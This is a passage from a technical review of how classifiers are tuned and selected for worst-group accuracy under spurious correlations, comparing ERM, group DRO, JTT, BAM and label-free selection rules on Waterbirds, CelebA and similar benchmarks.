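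The learning rate could have a surprisingly large effect on ERM's worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on CelebA with a penalty of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, without selecting an epoch, and it reached 37.8 percent. The later study used the same penalty, ten times the learning rate and a selected epoch, and ERM reached 79.7 percent. Sagawa and colleagues had chosen the highest learning rate at which training was stable. At higher rates, accuracy on blond men may swing widely from epoch to epoch, so selecting by worst-group accuracy can pick an unusually good checkpoint. None of the four papers tests this explanation.

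The search by Yang and colleagues also left out that region. They did not vary weight decay, and they stopped CelebA runs at 30,000 steps, whereas the ERM checkpoints that Idrissi and colleagues selected came after about 51,000 steps on average. The lower ERM score from Yang and colleagues is therefore not a failed replication of the strong baseline. It shows that even 16 random trials can produce a weak baseline if the search range excludes the good settings.

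Two papers' results on Waterbirds provide a rough natural experiment on batch size. Liu and colleagues used the code and the three pairs of hyperparameters from Sagawa and colleagues, but halved the batch size from 128 to 64 for computational convenience. Their ERM score was 72.6 instead of 63.7, a gain of 8.9 points without trying any more settings. Some of this gain could be variation between training runs. The error bars in the earlier paper reflect only the number of test images, and Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.7 points across three ERM runs on this dataset. But a higher score with smaller batches is consistent with the later search, in which the best ERM setting on Waterbirds used batches of four images. Liu and colleagues copied the group DRO score from the earlier paper, so they did not measure group DRO with the smaller batches.

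Other differences may have lowered group DRO's accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues do not list the group-size adjustment among the settings they searched, which might explain why group DRO scored 4.3 points lower on Waterbirds than in the original paper. They fixed the step size for the group weights at 0.1, whereas the default in the original code is 0.01. Their best group DRO setting on Waterbirds used the lowest learning rate and the highest weight decay in the grid, so a wider grid might have contained a better setting. Group DRO's 1.6-point lead on Waterbirds could therefore be an underestimate.

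A narrow hyperparameter search can also weaken group DRO. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues did not search over strong penalties, and group DRO reached only 78.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 12.8 points below the original result, even with model selection on test data.

The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the hyperparameter search. Yang and colleagues compared several pretrained models for ERM on Waterbirds, selecting without group labels. A vision transformer pretrained on the standard ImageNet dataset reached 49.4 percent worst-group accuracy, 3.2 points behind JTT with the same pretraining. The same architecture pretrained on SWAG, a larger and more varied dataset, reached 82.7 percent with ERM and 81.2 percent with JTT. If a paper tests its method on a newer pretrained network but copies the ERM score from an older one, the reported gain would include the effect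 of better pretraining.

The evidence indicates that ERM's score on Waterbirds and CelebA depends heavily on choices unrelated to groups. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trials, because no team in this comparison repeated an earlier ERM experiment and changed only that number. The 7.0-point mean lead that group DRO kept under equal selection is more informative than the original gains, because Idrissi and colleagues measured it against an ERM model with the same number of trials.

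### The precedent in domain generalization

Researchers in a neighboring field had encountered the same problem a year earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalization in which each data source is a separate domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets and gave each algorithm 20 random hyperparameter settings for every choice of test domain. They then selected from the same trained models in three ways:

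- By accuracy on held-out data pooled from the training domains.
- By leaving out one training domain at a time and averaging the accuracy on the omitted domains.
- By accuracy on held-out data from the test domain itself, with no early stopping and only one query per setting.

The table shows mean test accuracy over the seven datasets and accuracy on one of them, Colored MNIST. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the relationship between image and label differs between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain.

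| Selection data | Mean, ERM | Mean, group DRO | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Omitted training domain | 63.8 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On average, ERM beats group DRO under all three model-selection rules, and no algorithm beats ERM by more than a point. On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points when selection uses test-domain data, but by only 2.1 points when it uses a held-out training domain, and IRM falls slightly behind when it uses the training domains. Comparing IRM tuned on the test domain with ERM tuned on the training domains would show a gain of 18.2 points.

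Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ERM model outperformed all previously published results on the four datasets they compared. They suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They did not separate the effects of these factors, and they noted that the same changes might improve competing methods.

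DomainBed provides little evidence about group DRO's value for worst-group accuracy. It measures average accuracy on a domain absent from training, while in Waterbirds and CelebA every test group also appears in the training data. Group DRO's deficit of 1.5 points under the first rule is mostly due to one dataset, DomainNet, where it trails ERM by 7.5 points. The mean deficit over the other six datasets is 0.4 points. The study is more useful as an example of how to compare methods. To check whether a method had won through a lucky search, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated everything three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks.

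### The cost of tuning

Few teams have the compute for a search of that size. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller one. They tried 16 random settings per method, took the three with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and reran each with three random seeds. This still took 25 training runs per method and dataset, or more than 5,000 models in total. They report that choosing settings poorly can lower worst-group test accuracy by more than 70 percent, even within carefully chosen ranges.

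Tuning takes the most compute for methods that infer groups, such as JTT, because testing each first-stage setting normally requires training a second model. Joshi and colleagues propose measuring the quality of the inferred groups directly, and estimate that this reduces the compute needed for model selection by a factor of about 100. The reduction applies to the settings that determine the groups, but the second model's learning rate and stopping point still need tuning.

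Their results also show that ERM can do badly even with as many trials as its competitors. On SpuCoSun, a dataset they built with four classes and 16 groups, worst-group accuracy was 29.3 percent for ERM, 55.8 for JTT and 69.9 for group balancing. Average accuracy fell from 96.0 percent for ERM to 79.1 for group balancing. The 40-point worst-group gap between ERM and group balancing, with equal numbers of trials, suggests that large gains over ERM are not always due to a neglected baseline, although the CelebA results show how much such a gap can depend on the range of settings.

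### What an equal-budget comparison requires

Giving every method the same number of trials is a reasonable start, but some methods take longer per trial. Idrissi and colleagues report median training times of 39 minutes per epoch for ERM and group DRO, 74 for JTT and 5 for group subsampling. With the same total computing time and the same number of epochs per trial, researchers could test almost eight times as many settings for group subsampling as for group DRO, and about half as many for JTT. Researchers should therefore report both the number of trials and the computing time.

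The failures described above suggest several other rules for reporting:

- Publish the full search space for every method, ERM included, together with the selected settings. If a selected value lies at the edge of its range, extend the range and search again. Shared hyperparameters such as learning rate and weight decay should vary independently.
- Name the selection rule and the data it used for every row of the results table. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask authors who select on test-domain data to state how they limited access to those data.
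- Rerun the baselines with the same code, pretrained network and batch sizes as the new method, or mark the copied scores. A copied ERM score comes with someone else's tuning budget.
- Include class reweighting, and group reweighting if the training data have group labels. They need no hyperparameters beyond those of ERM.
- Repeat the search itself, because rerunning only the winning setting with new seeds does not show how much the result depended on which settings the search happened to draw.
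- Plot the expected best score against the number of trials. Readers can then compare the methods at the budget they have, and can see whether ERM was still improving when the search ended.

Plotting worst-group accuracy against the number of settings tried takes almost no extra work, since researchers already have the validation scores from their search. For CelebA, a plot from the 50 settings that Idrissi and colleagues tried would show how quickly ERM approaches 79.7 percent and how far group DRO leads after 3, 16 and 50 trials.

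## Ways to choose a model without group labels

In the comparisons by Liu, Idrissi and their colleagues, selecting models by average accuracy lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by at least 10 points. Average accuracy is the most obvious criterion when group labels are unavailable, but there are others. Validation data still have class labels, and measuring accuracy on one class can expose a failure that is not apparent from the overall average. Another option is to guess each validation example's group and use the guessed groups to select a model.

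All of these substitutes for group labels depend on assumptions about the data. Several also have hyperparameters, which researchers have sometimes tuned using the group labels the methods are meant to replace.

### Worst-class accuracy

Let $\pi_y$ be the share of the validation data that belongs to class $y$. The accuracy on that class is a weighted average over its groups:

$$\text{acc}_y(\theta) = \sum_{g \text{ in class } y} \frac{p_g}{\pi_y}\,\text{acc}_g(\theta)$$

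Worst-class selection chooses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst class. A group with weight $p_g$ in the overall average has weight $p_g/\pi_y$ in the accuracy of its own class, where $\pi_y$ is that class's share of the data. In a class that makes up 15 percent of the data, each group therefore counts almost seven times as much as it does in the overall average. The table shows how a 30-point fall in accuracy on the smallest group changes each score.

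| Validation data | Smallest group | Fall in average accuracy | Fall in accuracy on its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with the training set's proportions | Waterbirds on land | 0.35 points | 1.5 points |
| Waterbirds, actual balanced set | Waterbirds on land | 3.3 points | 15 points |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.27 points | 1.8 points |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation word | 0.22 points | 0.7 points |

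The rule protects the worst group only when that group is a large enough part of its class for the group's errors to noticeably lower the class's accuracy, and that class has the lowest accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared 14 selection criteria that need no group labels. For seven of them, the table gives the average drop in worst-group test accuracy, in points, relative to the best checkpoint in each run.

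| Criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (the mean of the class accuracies) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 2.6 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Smallest difference in accuracy between classes | 2.4 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
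| Highest AUROC (how well the model ranks examples) | 2.6 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Lowest validation loss | 12.5 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Highest average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy was best or tied for best on 10 of the 12 datasets. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, which is common practice, did about as badly as selecting by average accuracy.

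The F1 score's large loss on CelebA may occur because F1 combines the accuracy on a class with its precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct. A model that recognizes more blond men usually also calls more dark-haired people blond. This lowers precision, so a criterion that rewards precision can favor models that do badly on blond men. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest class precision. With group labels available throughout, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 26.4 points higher than ERM's, but its lowest precision was 61.5 percent, compared with 76.4 for ERM.

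Those losses cover only the choice of checkpoint. Yang and colleagues also published results from using the rule to choose hyperparameters. Across 17 methods, switching from worst-group to worst-class selection lowered average worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.5 on MultiNLI, 4.8 on CivilComments and 5.7 on CelebA.

### When the worst group is in the stronger class

The CelebA average doesn't show how much the drop differed between methods. ERM scored 57.6 percent under both selection rules, while JTT dropped the most, by 17.7 points. JTT's runs varied widely under worst-group selection, so its drop is hard to interpret. Most of the other large drops came from methods that even out the classes. Class reweighting fell from 81.5 to 69.6 percent, and balanced softmax, which corrects the training loss for class size, fell from 83.3 to 69.6 percent.

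For class reweighting, the published averages make it possible to work out why. If about 15 percent of the test images show blond people, as in the training set, the average and balanced accuracies imply these class accuracies:

| | Worst-group selection | Worst-class selection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on people who are not blond | About 91 | About 94 |
| Accuracy on blond people | About 96 | About 94 |
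| Worst-group accuracy | 81.5 | 69.6 |

Worst-class selection raised the lower of the two class accuracies by about three points, as intended, by picking a model that predicts "blond" less readily. This lowered accuracy on blond men. The blond class had the higher accuracy of the two under worst-group selection, so selecting for the lower class accuracy did not prevent the drop.

ERM's accuracy was about 90 percent on blond people and 96 percent on everyone else. A checkpoint that did better on blond people, the class with lower accuracy, was likely to do better on blond men too, so the two rules agreed.

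On CivilComments, worst-class selection also lowered the worst-group accuracy of class reweighting, from 69.9 to 59.3 percent, but it shifted accuracy between the classes in the opposite direction. By the same calculation, it appears to have raised accuracy on toxic comments from about 77 to 82 percent and lowered it on non-toxic comments from about 84 to 80 percent. The worst group was then probably a set of non-toxic comments that mention a particular identity. In both cases, the rule chose a model with nearly equal accuracy across classes, but the worst group would have done better with a model that favored one class.

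### Rare groups and balanced classes

Worst-class accuracy can also fail when the worst group is a small part of its class. Take the two invented Waterbirds checkpoints, A with 86 percent accuracy on its worst group and B with 60. If the validation data have the training set's proportions, worst-class accuracy is 92.7 percent for A and 95.1 percent for B, so the rule picks B. Only 5 percent of waterbirds are on land, so B's 26-point deficit on them is outweighed by its four-point lead on the other 95 percent. On the balanced validation set, worst-class accuracy is 89.5 percent for A and 78.5 percent for B, so the rule picks A.

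The small losses measured on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform on a random subset of the training data. CelebA is a better guide because its validation set has roughly the same group proportions as its training set.

Balanced accuracy and average accuracy are identical when all classes have the same size, so selecting a model by either one loses the same 3.7 points on MultiNLI, which has three equal classes. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which measures only the weakest class, loses 1.9 points. The improvement is modest because, although a rare group counts three times as much in its class as in the average, entailments with a negation word still make up only about 2 percent of their class.

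On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy drops more when the rule also chooses the hyperparameters. ERM falls from 69.5 to 66.4 and CVaR DRO from 63.0 to 48.2. Class labels would be little help in choosing a model on a dataset with balanced classes and a shortcut that hurts predictions for some examples in every class.

### The difference in accuracy between classes

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, proposed stopping where the classes have the most similar accuracies. For $C$ classes, they average the gap over all pairs:

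$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le C} \left|\text{acc}_i - \text{acc}_j\right|$$

With two classes, ClassDiff is the absolute difference between their accuracies. It is based on the idea that worst-group accuracy tends to peak when all groups have similar accuracies. Li and colleagues proved that if no two groups' accuracies differ by more than $\epsilon$, then ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$. Each class accuracy is an average of its groups' accuracies, so two class accuracies can't differ by more than the highest and lowest group accuracies do.

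A small ClassDiff does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, and model selection needs something close to that guarantee. A classifier that looks only at the background in Waterbirds gets 95 percent of landbirds and 95 percent of waterbirds right if the data have the training proportions, and 50 percent of each on the balanced validation set. Its ClassDiff is zero in both cases, although it misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background. Selecting by ClassDiff would rank this classifier above almost any other, whereas selecting by worst-class accuracy would at least rule it out on the balanced set.

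Li and colleagues used the rule with a method that makes this outcome less likely. Their method, BAM, is a variant of JTT. In its first stage, every training example $i$ gets an extra trainable vector $b_i$, which the algorithm adds to the network's output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\right)$$

An example's extra vector can fit its label when the example is hard for the network, so the network learns less from that example and relies more on the shortcut. BAM then drops the extra vectors, collects the examples the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with those examples repeated many times. Li and colleagues apply ClassDiff in this second stage, when the repeated examples already penalize a network that relies only on the shortcut.

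They selected JTT and BAM by both rules, with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | JTT, worst-group selection | JTT, ClassDiff | BAM, worst-group selection | BAM, ClassDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
| CivilComments | 77.7 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

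Both methods lose about one point on average. JTT lost much more in its original paper when models were selected by average accuracy, 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. The CelebA losses of 3.3 and 3.4 points are about the size of the standard deviations under ClassDiff. On CivilComments, the means and standard deviations are identical under the two rules, which suggests that both rules selected the same models.

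Li and colleagues also tested the rule on artificial datasets in which they varied the class and group sizes. In all 108 experiments, a smaller class difference went with higher worst-group accuracy. The validation splits were random, so the result doesn't depend on someone having balanced the groups. But every experiment used BAM, so they don't show whether ClassDiff would work for ERM or for a method that leaves the shortcut intact.

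The broader comparison by Yang and colleagues is less favorable to ClassDiff, which lost more than selection by worst-class accuracy did on 11 of the 12 datasets. On NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes, ClassDiff lost 27.2 points and worst-class accuracy lost 5.3. One possible reason is that an early checkpoint can be about equally bad on all 60 classes. The differences between its class accuracies are then small, so ClassDiff may select it, even though its worst-class accuracy is low.

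Li and colleagues also had to modify the rule for Waterbirds, because after about 30 epochs the class difference could fluctuate sharply while the model was learning nothing useful. They ignored any checkpoint where the difference had changed by more than 10 points since the previous one.

### Validation groups inferred from the data

A researcher who can sort the validation examples into approximate groups can apply worst-group selection as usual. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, did this for images with a method called GramClust:

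1. Train a separate network for one epoch with ERM, so that it picks up the easiest shortcuts.
2. Describe each image by which of the network's features occur together.
3. Sort the training images into two clusters by these descriptions.
4. Cross the clusters with the classes to get four inferred groups, and train group DRO on them.
5. Assign each validation image to one of the same clusters, and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst inferred group.

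The descriptions in the second step are Gram matrices. If $\phi(x)$ holds the values of $C$ features at $M$ positions in the image, the matrix is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{M}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Each entry of a Gram matrix records how strongly two features occur at the same positions, wherever those are. Gram matrices capture texture and color better than shape, and researchers first used them to copy the style of one picture onto another. GramClust therefore assumes that the spurious attribute shows up as a difference in visual style. This assumption is reasonable for telling a forest background from a lake, but less obviously so for gender.

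| Test data | Selected with true groups | Selected with inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| CelebA, worst group | 77.9 | 80.3 |
| COCO-on-Places-224, objects on random backgrounds | 72.4 | 73.2 |

These scores do not show that inferred groups select better models than true groups do. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the first column uses settings that Sagawa and colleagues found for ordinary group DRO, and Roburin and colleagues did not search again for GramClust. On Waterbirds, the inferred groups led to the same learning rate and penalty, so both scores describe the same model. On CelebA, the search results include only four settings, and the best two were 0.4 points apart on the inferred validation groups.

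Still, the clusters matched the true backgrounds for 93.4 percent of the Waterbirds validation images. The two invented checkpoints can show roughly whether that is accurate enough when the validation data are skewed. Suppose that 6.6 percent of images end up in the wrong cluster, regardless of whether the model classifies them correctly. With the training set's counts, the inferred group of waterbirds on land would contain 52 real members and 70 waterbirds on water. Although most of these images don't belong in the group, A scores 90.0 percent on it and B scores 81.2, so A is selected. The choice would change only if about a quarter of the images were in the wrong cluster.

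Inferred groups can thus work on the skewed data where worst-class accuracy fails. Errors in the inferred groups may also do less harm than this calculation assumes. Roburin and colleagues show misassigned Waterbirds images with ambiguous backgrounds, such as scenes labeled as water that are full of vegetation. A classifier that relies on the background would probably make mistakes on those images too, so counting them as land might help reveal that reliance.

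The greater danger is that the clusters follow the wrong attribute. Roburin and colleagues trained group DRO on clusters from three kinds of features, with the same hyperparameters each time. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 53.7 percent with the final features of a ResNet-50, 69.8 with the mean and variance of each feature, and 77.9 with Gram matrices. These runs used the clusters for training, but clusters that miss the relevant attribute would mislead model selection just as much.

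Another way to form validation groups is to split each class into the examples a deliberately biased model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. If the model has learned only the background, the waterbirds it misclassifies are the ones on land, so the split recovers the groups. However, mislabeled images will also end up among its mistakes. When a good model classifies those images correctly, its predictions disagree with the labels and count as errors, so the score on this inferred group can penalize the better candidate.

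Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) instead searches for a way to split the data into two parts on which a trained model behaves as differently as possible. It assumes that the spurious attribute is the main cause of variation in the model's behavior.

### How recent papers choose their models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about selection. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses worst-class accuracy in its comparisons without group labels. The method first trains a network to output an amount of evidence $e_k(x) \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and computes its uncertainty as

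$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(e_k(x) + 1\right)}$$

The uncertainty $u(x)$ is 1 when the network has no evidence for any class, and it falls as evidence accumulates. A second stage corrects the model on a separate calibration set with equal numbers of examples from each class, weighting the misclassified examples according to $u(x)$. Neither stage uses group labels. Worst-class accuracy can also be used to choose the number of epochs over which the first stage's penalty on excess evidence reaches full strength.

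A practitioner without group labels could follow this protocol, but the method is subject to the weaknesses of worst-class accuracy. Balancing the classes during the second stage may bring their accuracies close together. When class accuracies were close in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, worst-class selection picked models with low accuracy on blond men.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* takes the opposite approach and selects every method, ERM included, by worst-group accuracy.

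Jo and colleagues reported that POTER reached 90.9 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the model was chosen with group labels and 89.3 percent when it was chosen without them. More papers should report both figures, preferably on datasets whose validation sets are not balanced.

Scores from different protocols aren't directly comparable. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the CelebA score for class reweighting alone differs by 12 points between worst-group and worst-class selection. Many papers claim a smaller gain than this for a new method.

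### Group labels that return through the settings

Even when a selection rule uses no group labels, the candidate settings may have been chosen with them. Li and colleagues took the batch size, learning rate and penalty for their image experiments largely from the JTT paper, where Liu and colleagues had tuned with validation group labels. They searched only narrow ranges for the other settings. On CelebA, they tried one or two epochs for BAM's first stage and 50, 70 or 100 repetitions of the misclassified images. Liu and colleagues had selected one epoch and 50 repetitions for JTT. Li and colleagues therefore used ClassDiff to choose only among settings that there was already reason to think were likely to work.

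JTT's results on CelebA suggest that the search range can matter a lot. JTT scored 75.4 percent when Li and colleagues selected it by ClassDiff and 48.3 percent when Yang and colleagues selected it by worst-class accuracy. The search ranges are a likelier cause of this 27-point gap than the selection rules, which lost similar amounts on CelebA in the checkpoint comparison. Yang and colleagues used learning rates at least ten times as high, did not try strong penalties, and gave JTT's first model between 20 and 80 percent of the training steps. On CelebA, 20 percent is more than two epochs, so their search excluded the one-epoch setting.

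Li and colleagues' filter for sudden jumps raises a similar question. They describe the problem using a plot of worst-group accuracy alongside the class difference. Someone without group labels would see the class difference jump, but might not know whether to distrust the checkpoints before or after the jump.

GramClust has this problem more directly. Its final selection step needs no group labels, but Roburin and colleagues used such labels when choosing how to form the clusters that step depends on. They compared layers of the network by how well the resulting clusters matched the true backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation images, and reached the same conclusion with the true attribute on CelebA. They then used the best layer for every dataset. They also chose two clusters after comparing numbers from 2 to 32 on Waterbirds, though performance there dropped only slightly with more clusters.

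Roburin and colleagues point out the same dependence in earlier work. EIIL and GEORGE, which clusters a network's features, both infer their training groups, but then train with hyperparameters from the group DRO paper. Sagawa and colleagues had found those hyperparameters using true group labels on the validation data.

One remedy is to use a method whose results depend less on its settings, so that a poor choice does less damage. On Waterbirds, BAM's extra vectors made it less sensitive to the length of the first stage. Without them ($\lambda = 0$), worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2 to 68.9 percent as the first stage grew from 80 to 120 epochs. With $\lambda = 70$, it stayed between 88.5 and 88.8 percent. The number of repetitions still mattered, since accuracy was 80.1 percent with 20 repetitions and between 88.4 and 90.1 percent with 70 to 180. A high number is therefore the better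 guess on this dataset, but finding that out required group labels.

A stricter test of a label-free rule would fix the rule and its settings on some datasets, then apply them unchanged to others, using group labels there only to compute the final test score. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they used the same search ranges for all datasets that share a type of network. But they identified worst-class accuracy as the best criterion by comparing 14 candidates against worst-group test accuracy on the same 12 datasets. The criterion performed consistently across those datasets, so its success is unlikely to be luck, but a new dataset could still have its worst group in the class with higher accuracy, which the criterion does not measure.

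## How many held-out group labels are needed, and what else they could buy

The CelebA validation set has group labels for 19,867 photographs, but only 182 show blond men. When blond men are the worst group, worst-group selection ranks models by their accuracy on those 182 photographs. The number of labels a researcher needs therefore depends mainly on how many fall in the smallest groups. It also depends on how the researcher uses them, since labels can help train a model as well as choose one.

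### Sampling error and selection optimism

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$, and the validation set contains $m$ randomly drawn examples of that group. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

For a model with 85 percent accuracy on a group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.1 points with 133 examples, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set. With 13 examples it is 9.9 points, so the same model could easily score 75 or 95 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

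Worst-group selection keeps the model with the highest of many such scores, and chance tends to have raised that score. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85 percent, and their validation scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The largest of the 50 errors averages about 2.25 standard deviations, so the highest validation score averages about 92 percent, seven points too high. With 13 examples, each model has a 12 percent chance of classifying all of them correctly, so about six of the 50 would tie at 100 percent.

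This optimism doesn't carry over to the test score, because the test images played no part in the choice. The winner's test accuracy still averages 85 percent. It has a sampling error of about 1.4 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set and 2.7 points for CelebA's 180 blond men, but that error does not systematically raise the winner's score. The reported accuracy is inflated only when researchers report the validation score itself or select on test data, as Yang and colleagues did in one of their comparisons.

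Seven points is also more than a real search would usually produce. All the candidates classify the same validation images, so an image that is hard for every model lowers all the scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged. If half of the error variance is shared, the excess falls to about five points. Taking the minimum over groups offsets some of the excess because it lowers the measured score. If a model has a true accuracy of 85 percent on each of two groups, with independent errors of 3.1 points, the lower of its two measured accuracies averages about 83 percent.

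Choosing among equally good models does no harm, since any of them would do. The damage comes when the candidates differ and luck promotes a worse one. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy across the candidates and $\sigma_e$ that of the validation errors. If both are normally distributed and independent, a fraction $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. With 50 candidates, the winner's true accuracy exceeds the average by about

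$$2.25 \times \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

For candidates that vary by five points, selecting with perfect measurement would gain 11.2 points over picking at random. With 133 examples in the worst group, the gain is 9.6 points, and with 13 it is roughly 5. Selecting with 13 labeled examples is therefore much better than selecting with none, but it loses about half of the possible gain.

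### JTT with smaller validation sets

Liu and colleagues tested this by tuning JTT on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the usual validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The group counts are estimates, assuming that the smaller sets kept the original proportions.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | JTT, Waterbirds | Blond men | JTT, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
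| All | 133 | 86.7 | 182 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | About 27 | 84.0 | About 36 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | About 13 | 86.9 | About 18 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | About 7 | 76.0 | About 9 | 82.2 |

JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 labeled images and lost more than 10 points when that number was halved. On CelebA it held up with 993. (The caption of the original table places the drop on CelebA, but the numbers show it on Waterbirds.)

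The small changes mean little. CelebA's apparent gain from 81.1 to 82.2 percent is two of the 180 blond men in the test set. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the data gave a better result than a fifth, probably because of a lucky choice, and the table has only one result for each size. The drop to 76.0 percent is much larger. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, it corresponds to about 70 test images, so selection must have picked a substantially worse model.

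Model selection still worked on CelebA with about nine blond men but failed on Waterbirds with about seven waterbirds on land. One likely reason is that the bad candidates on CelebA are much worse, and a handful of labels can rule out a very bad model even when it can't rank the decent ones. A model like the one that average selection picked for JTT on CelebA, with 40.6 percent worst-group accuracy, has about a 0.03 percent chance of classifying all nine blond men correctly. Its Waterbirds counterpart, at 62.5 percent, has almost a 4 percent chance of classifying all seven waterbirds correctly, and among 50 such models at least one would probably do so.

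The 119 images also understate how much labeling ordinary data would require, because they come from a balanced validation set. If the data had the training set's proportions, a researcher would have to label about 1,100 images to find 13 waterbirds on land.

### Labels for part of the validation set

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* studied a more common situation, in which all the validation data have class labels but only some have group labels. It selected models by a weighted mean of the average accuracy on all validation examples and the worst-group accuracy on a labeled fraction $p$ of the minority examples. The results shown here for the paper's own method, BR-DRO, are for the version that limits its reweighting function with an $\ell_2$ penalty. The last column shows the scores under ordinary worst-group selection.

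| Method and dataset | No group labels | 2% | 5% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 62.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| LfF, Waterbirds | 48.6 | 58.9 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| CVaR DRO, Waterbirds | 63.9 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| BR-DRO, Waterbirds | 68.9 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| JTT, CelebA | 42.1 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| LfF, CelebA | 34.0 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
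| CVaR DRO, CelebA | 33.6 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| BR-DRO, CelebA | 55.8 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

With 10 percent of the labels, no method was more than 2.2 points below its score with all of them. The first few labels often helped the most. JTT gained 26 points with labels for 2 percent of CelebA's blond men, or about four photographs.

At 5 percent, JTT again lost about nine points on Waterbirds and almost nothing on CelebA, close to what Liu and colleagues found. The agreement is encouraging, but the second team used the JTT code and settings from Liu's team, so the results are not fully independent.

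The fraction $p$ also set the weight of worst-group accuracy in the selection score, so some of the improvement as $p$ increases may come from the heavier weight rather than the additional labels. If the remaining weight went to average accuracy, a 30-point fall in worst-group accuracy lowered the score by 0.6 points at 2 percent and by 3 points at 10 percent. A researcher with 2 percent of the labels could give worst-group accuracy more weight, but the selection might then rely on three or four examples.

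### Two examples per group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* deliberately made labels scarce. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with the spurious attribute matching the class 98 percent of the time in at least one class. That left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. The study selected models by the mean of the four group accuracies, so one rare validation image could move the score by 12.5 points. A model that gets half of a rare group right has a one-in-four chance of classifying both validation images correctly.

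P-ClArC, one of the methods tested, removes the direction that encodes the spurious attribute from a network's internal features, at a layer the researcher must choose. In one version of the CelebA hair-color task, validation accuracy was highest when the direction was removed at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest when it was removed at layer 6. On synthetic images of colored squares, both peaked at the same layer. This may be because two examples can adequately represent a group whose members differ only in brightness, but can hardly represent a group as varied as blond men.

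Selection also went wrong on a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, where every group had more than two validation images. The selected P-ClArC model had a mean group accuracy of 76.6 percent. Another candidate, which differed only in how it estimated the direction to remove, reached 81.1 percent.

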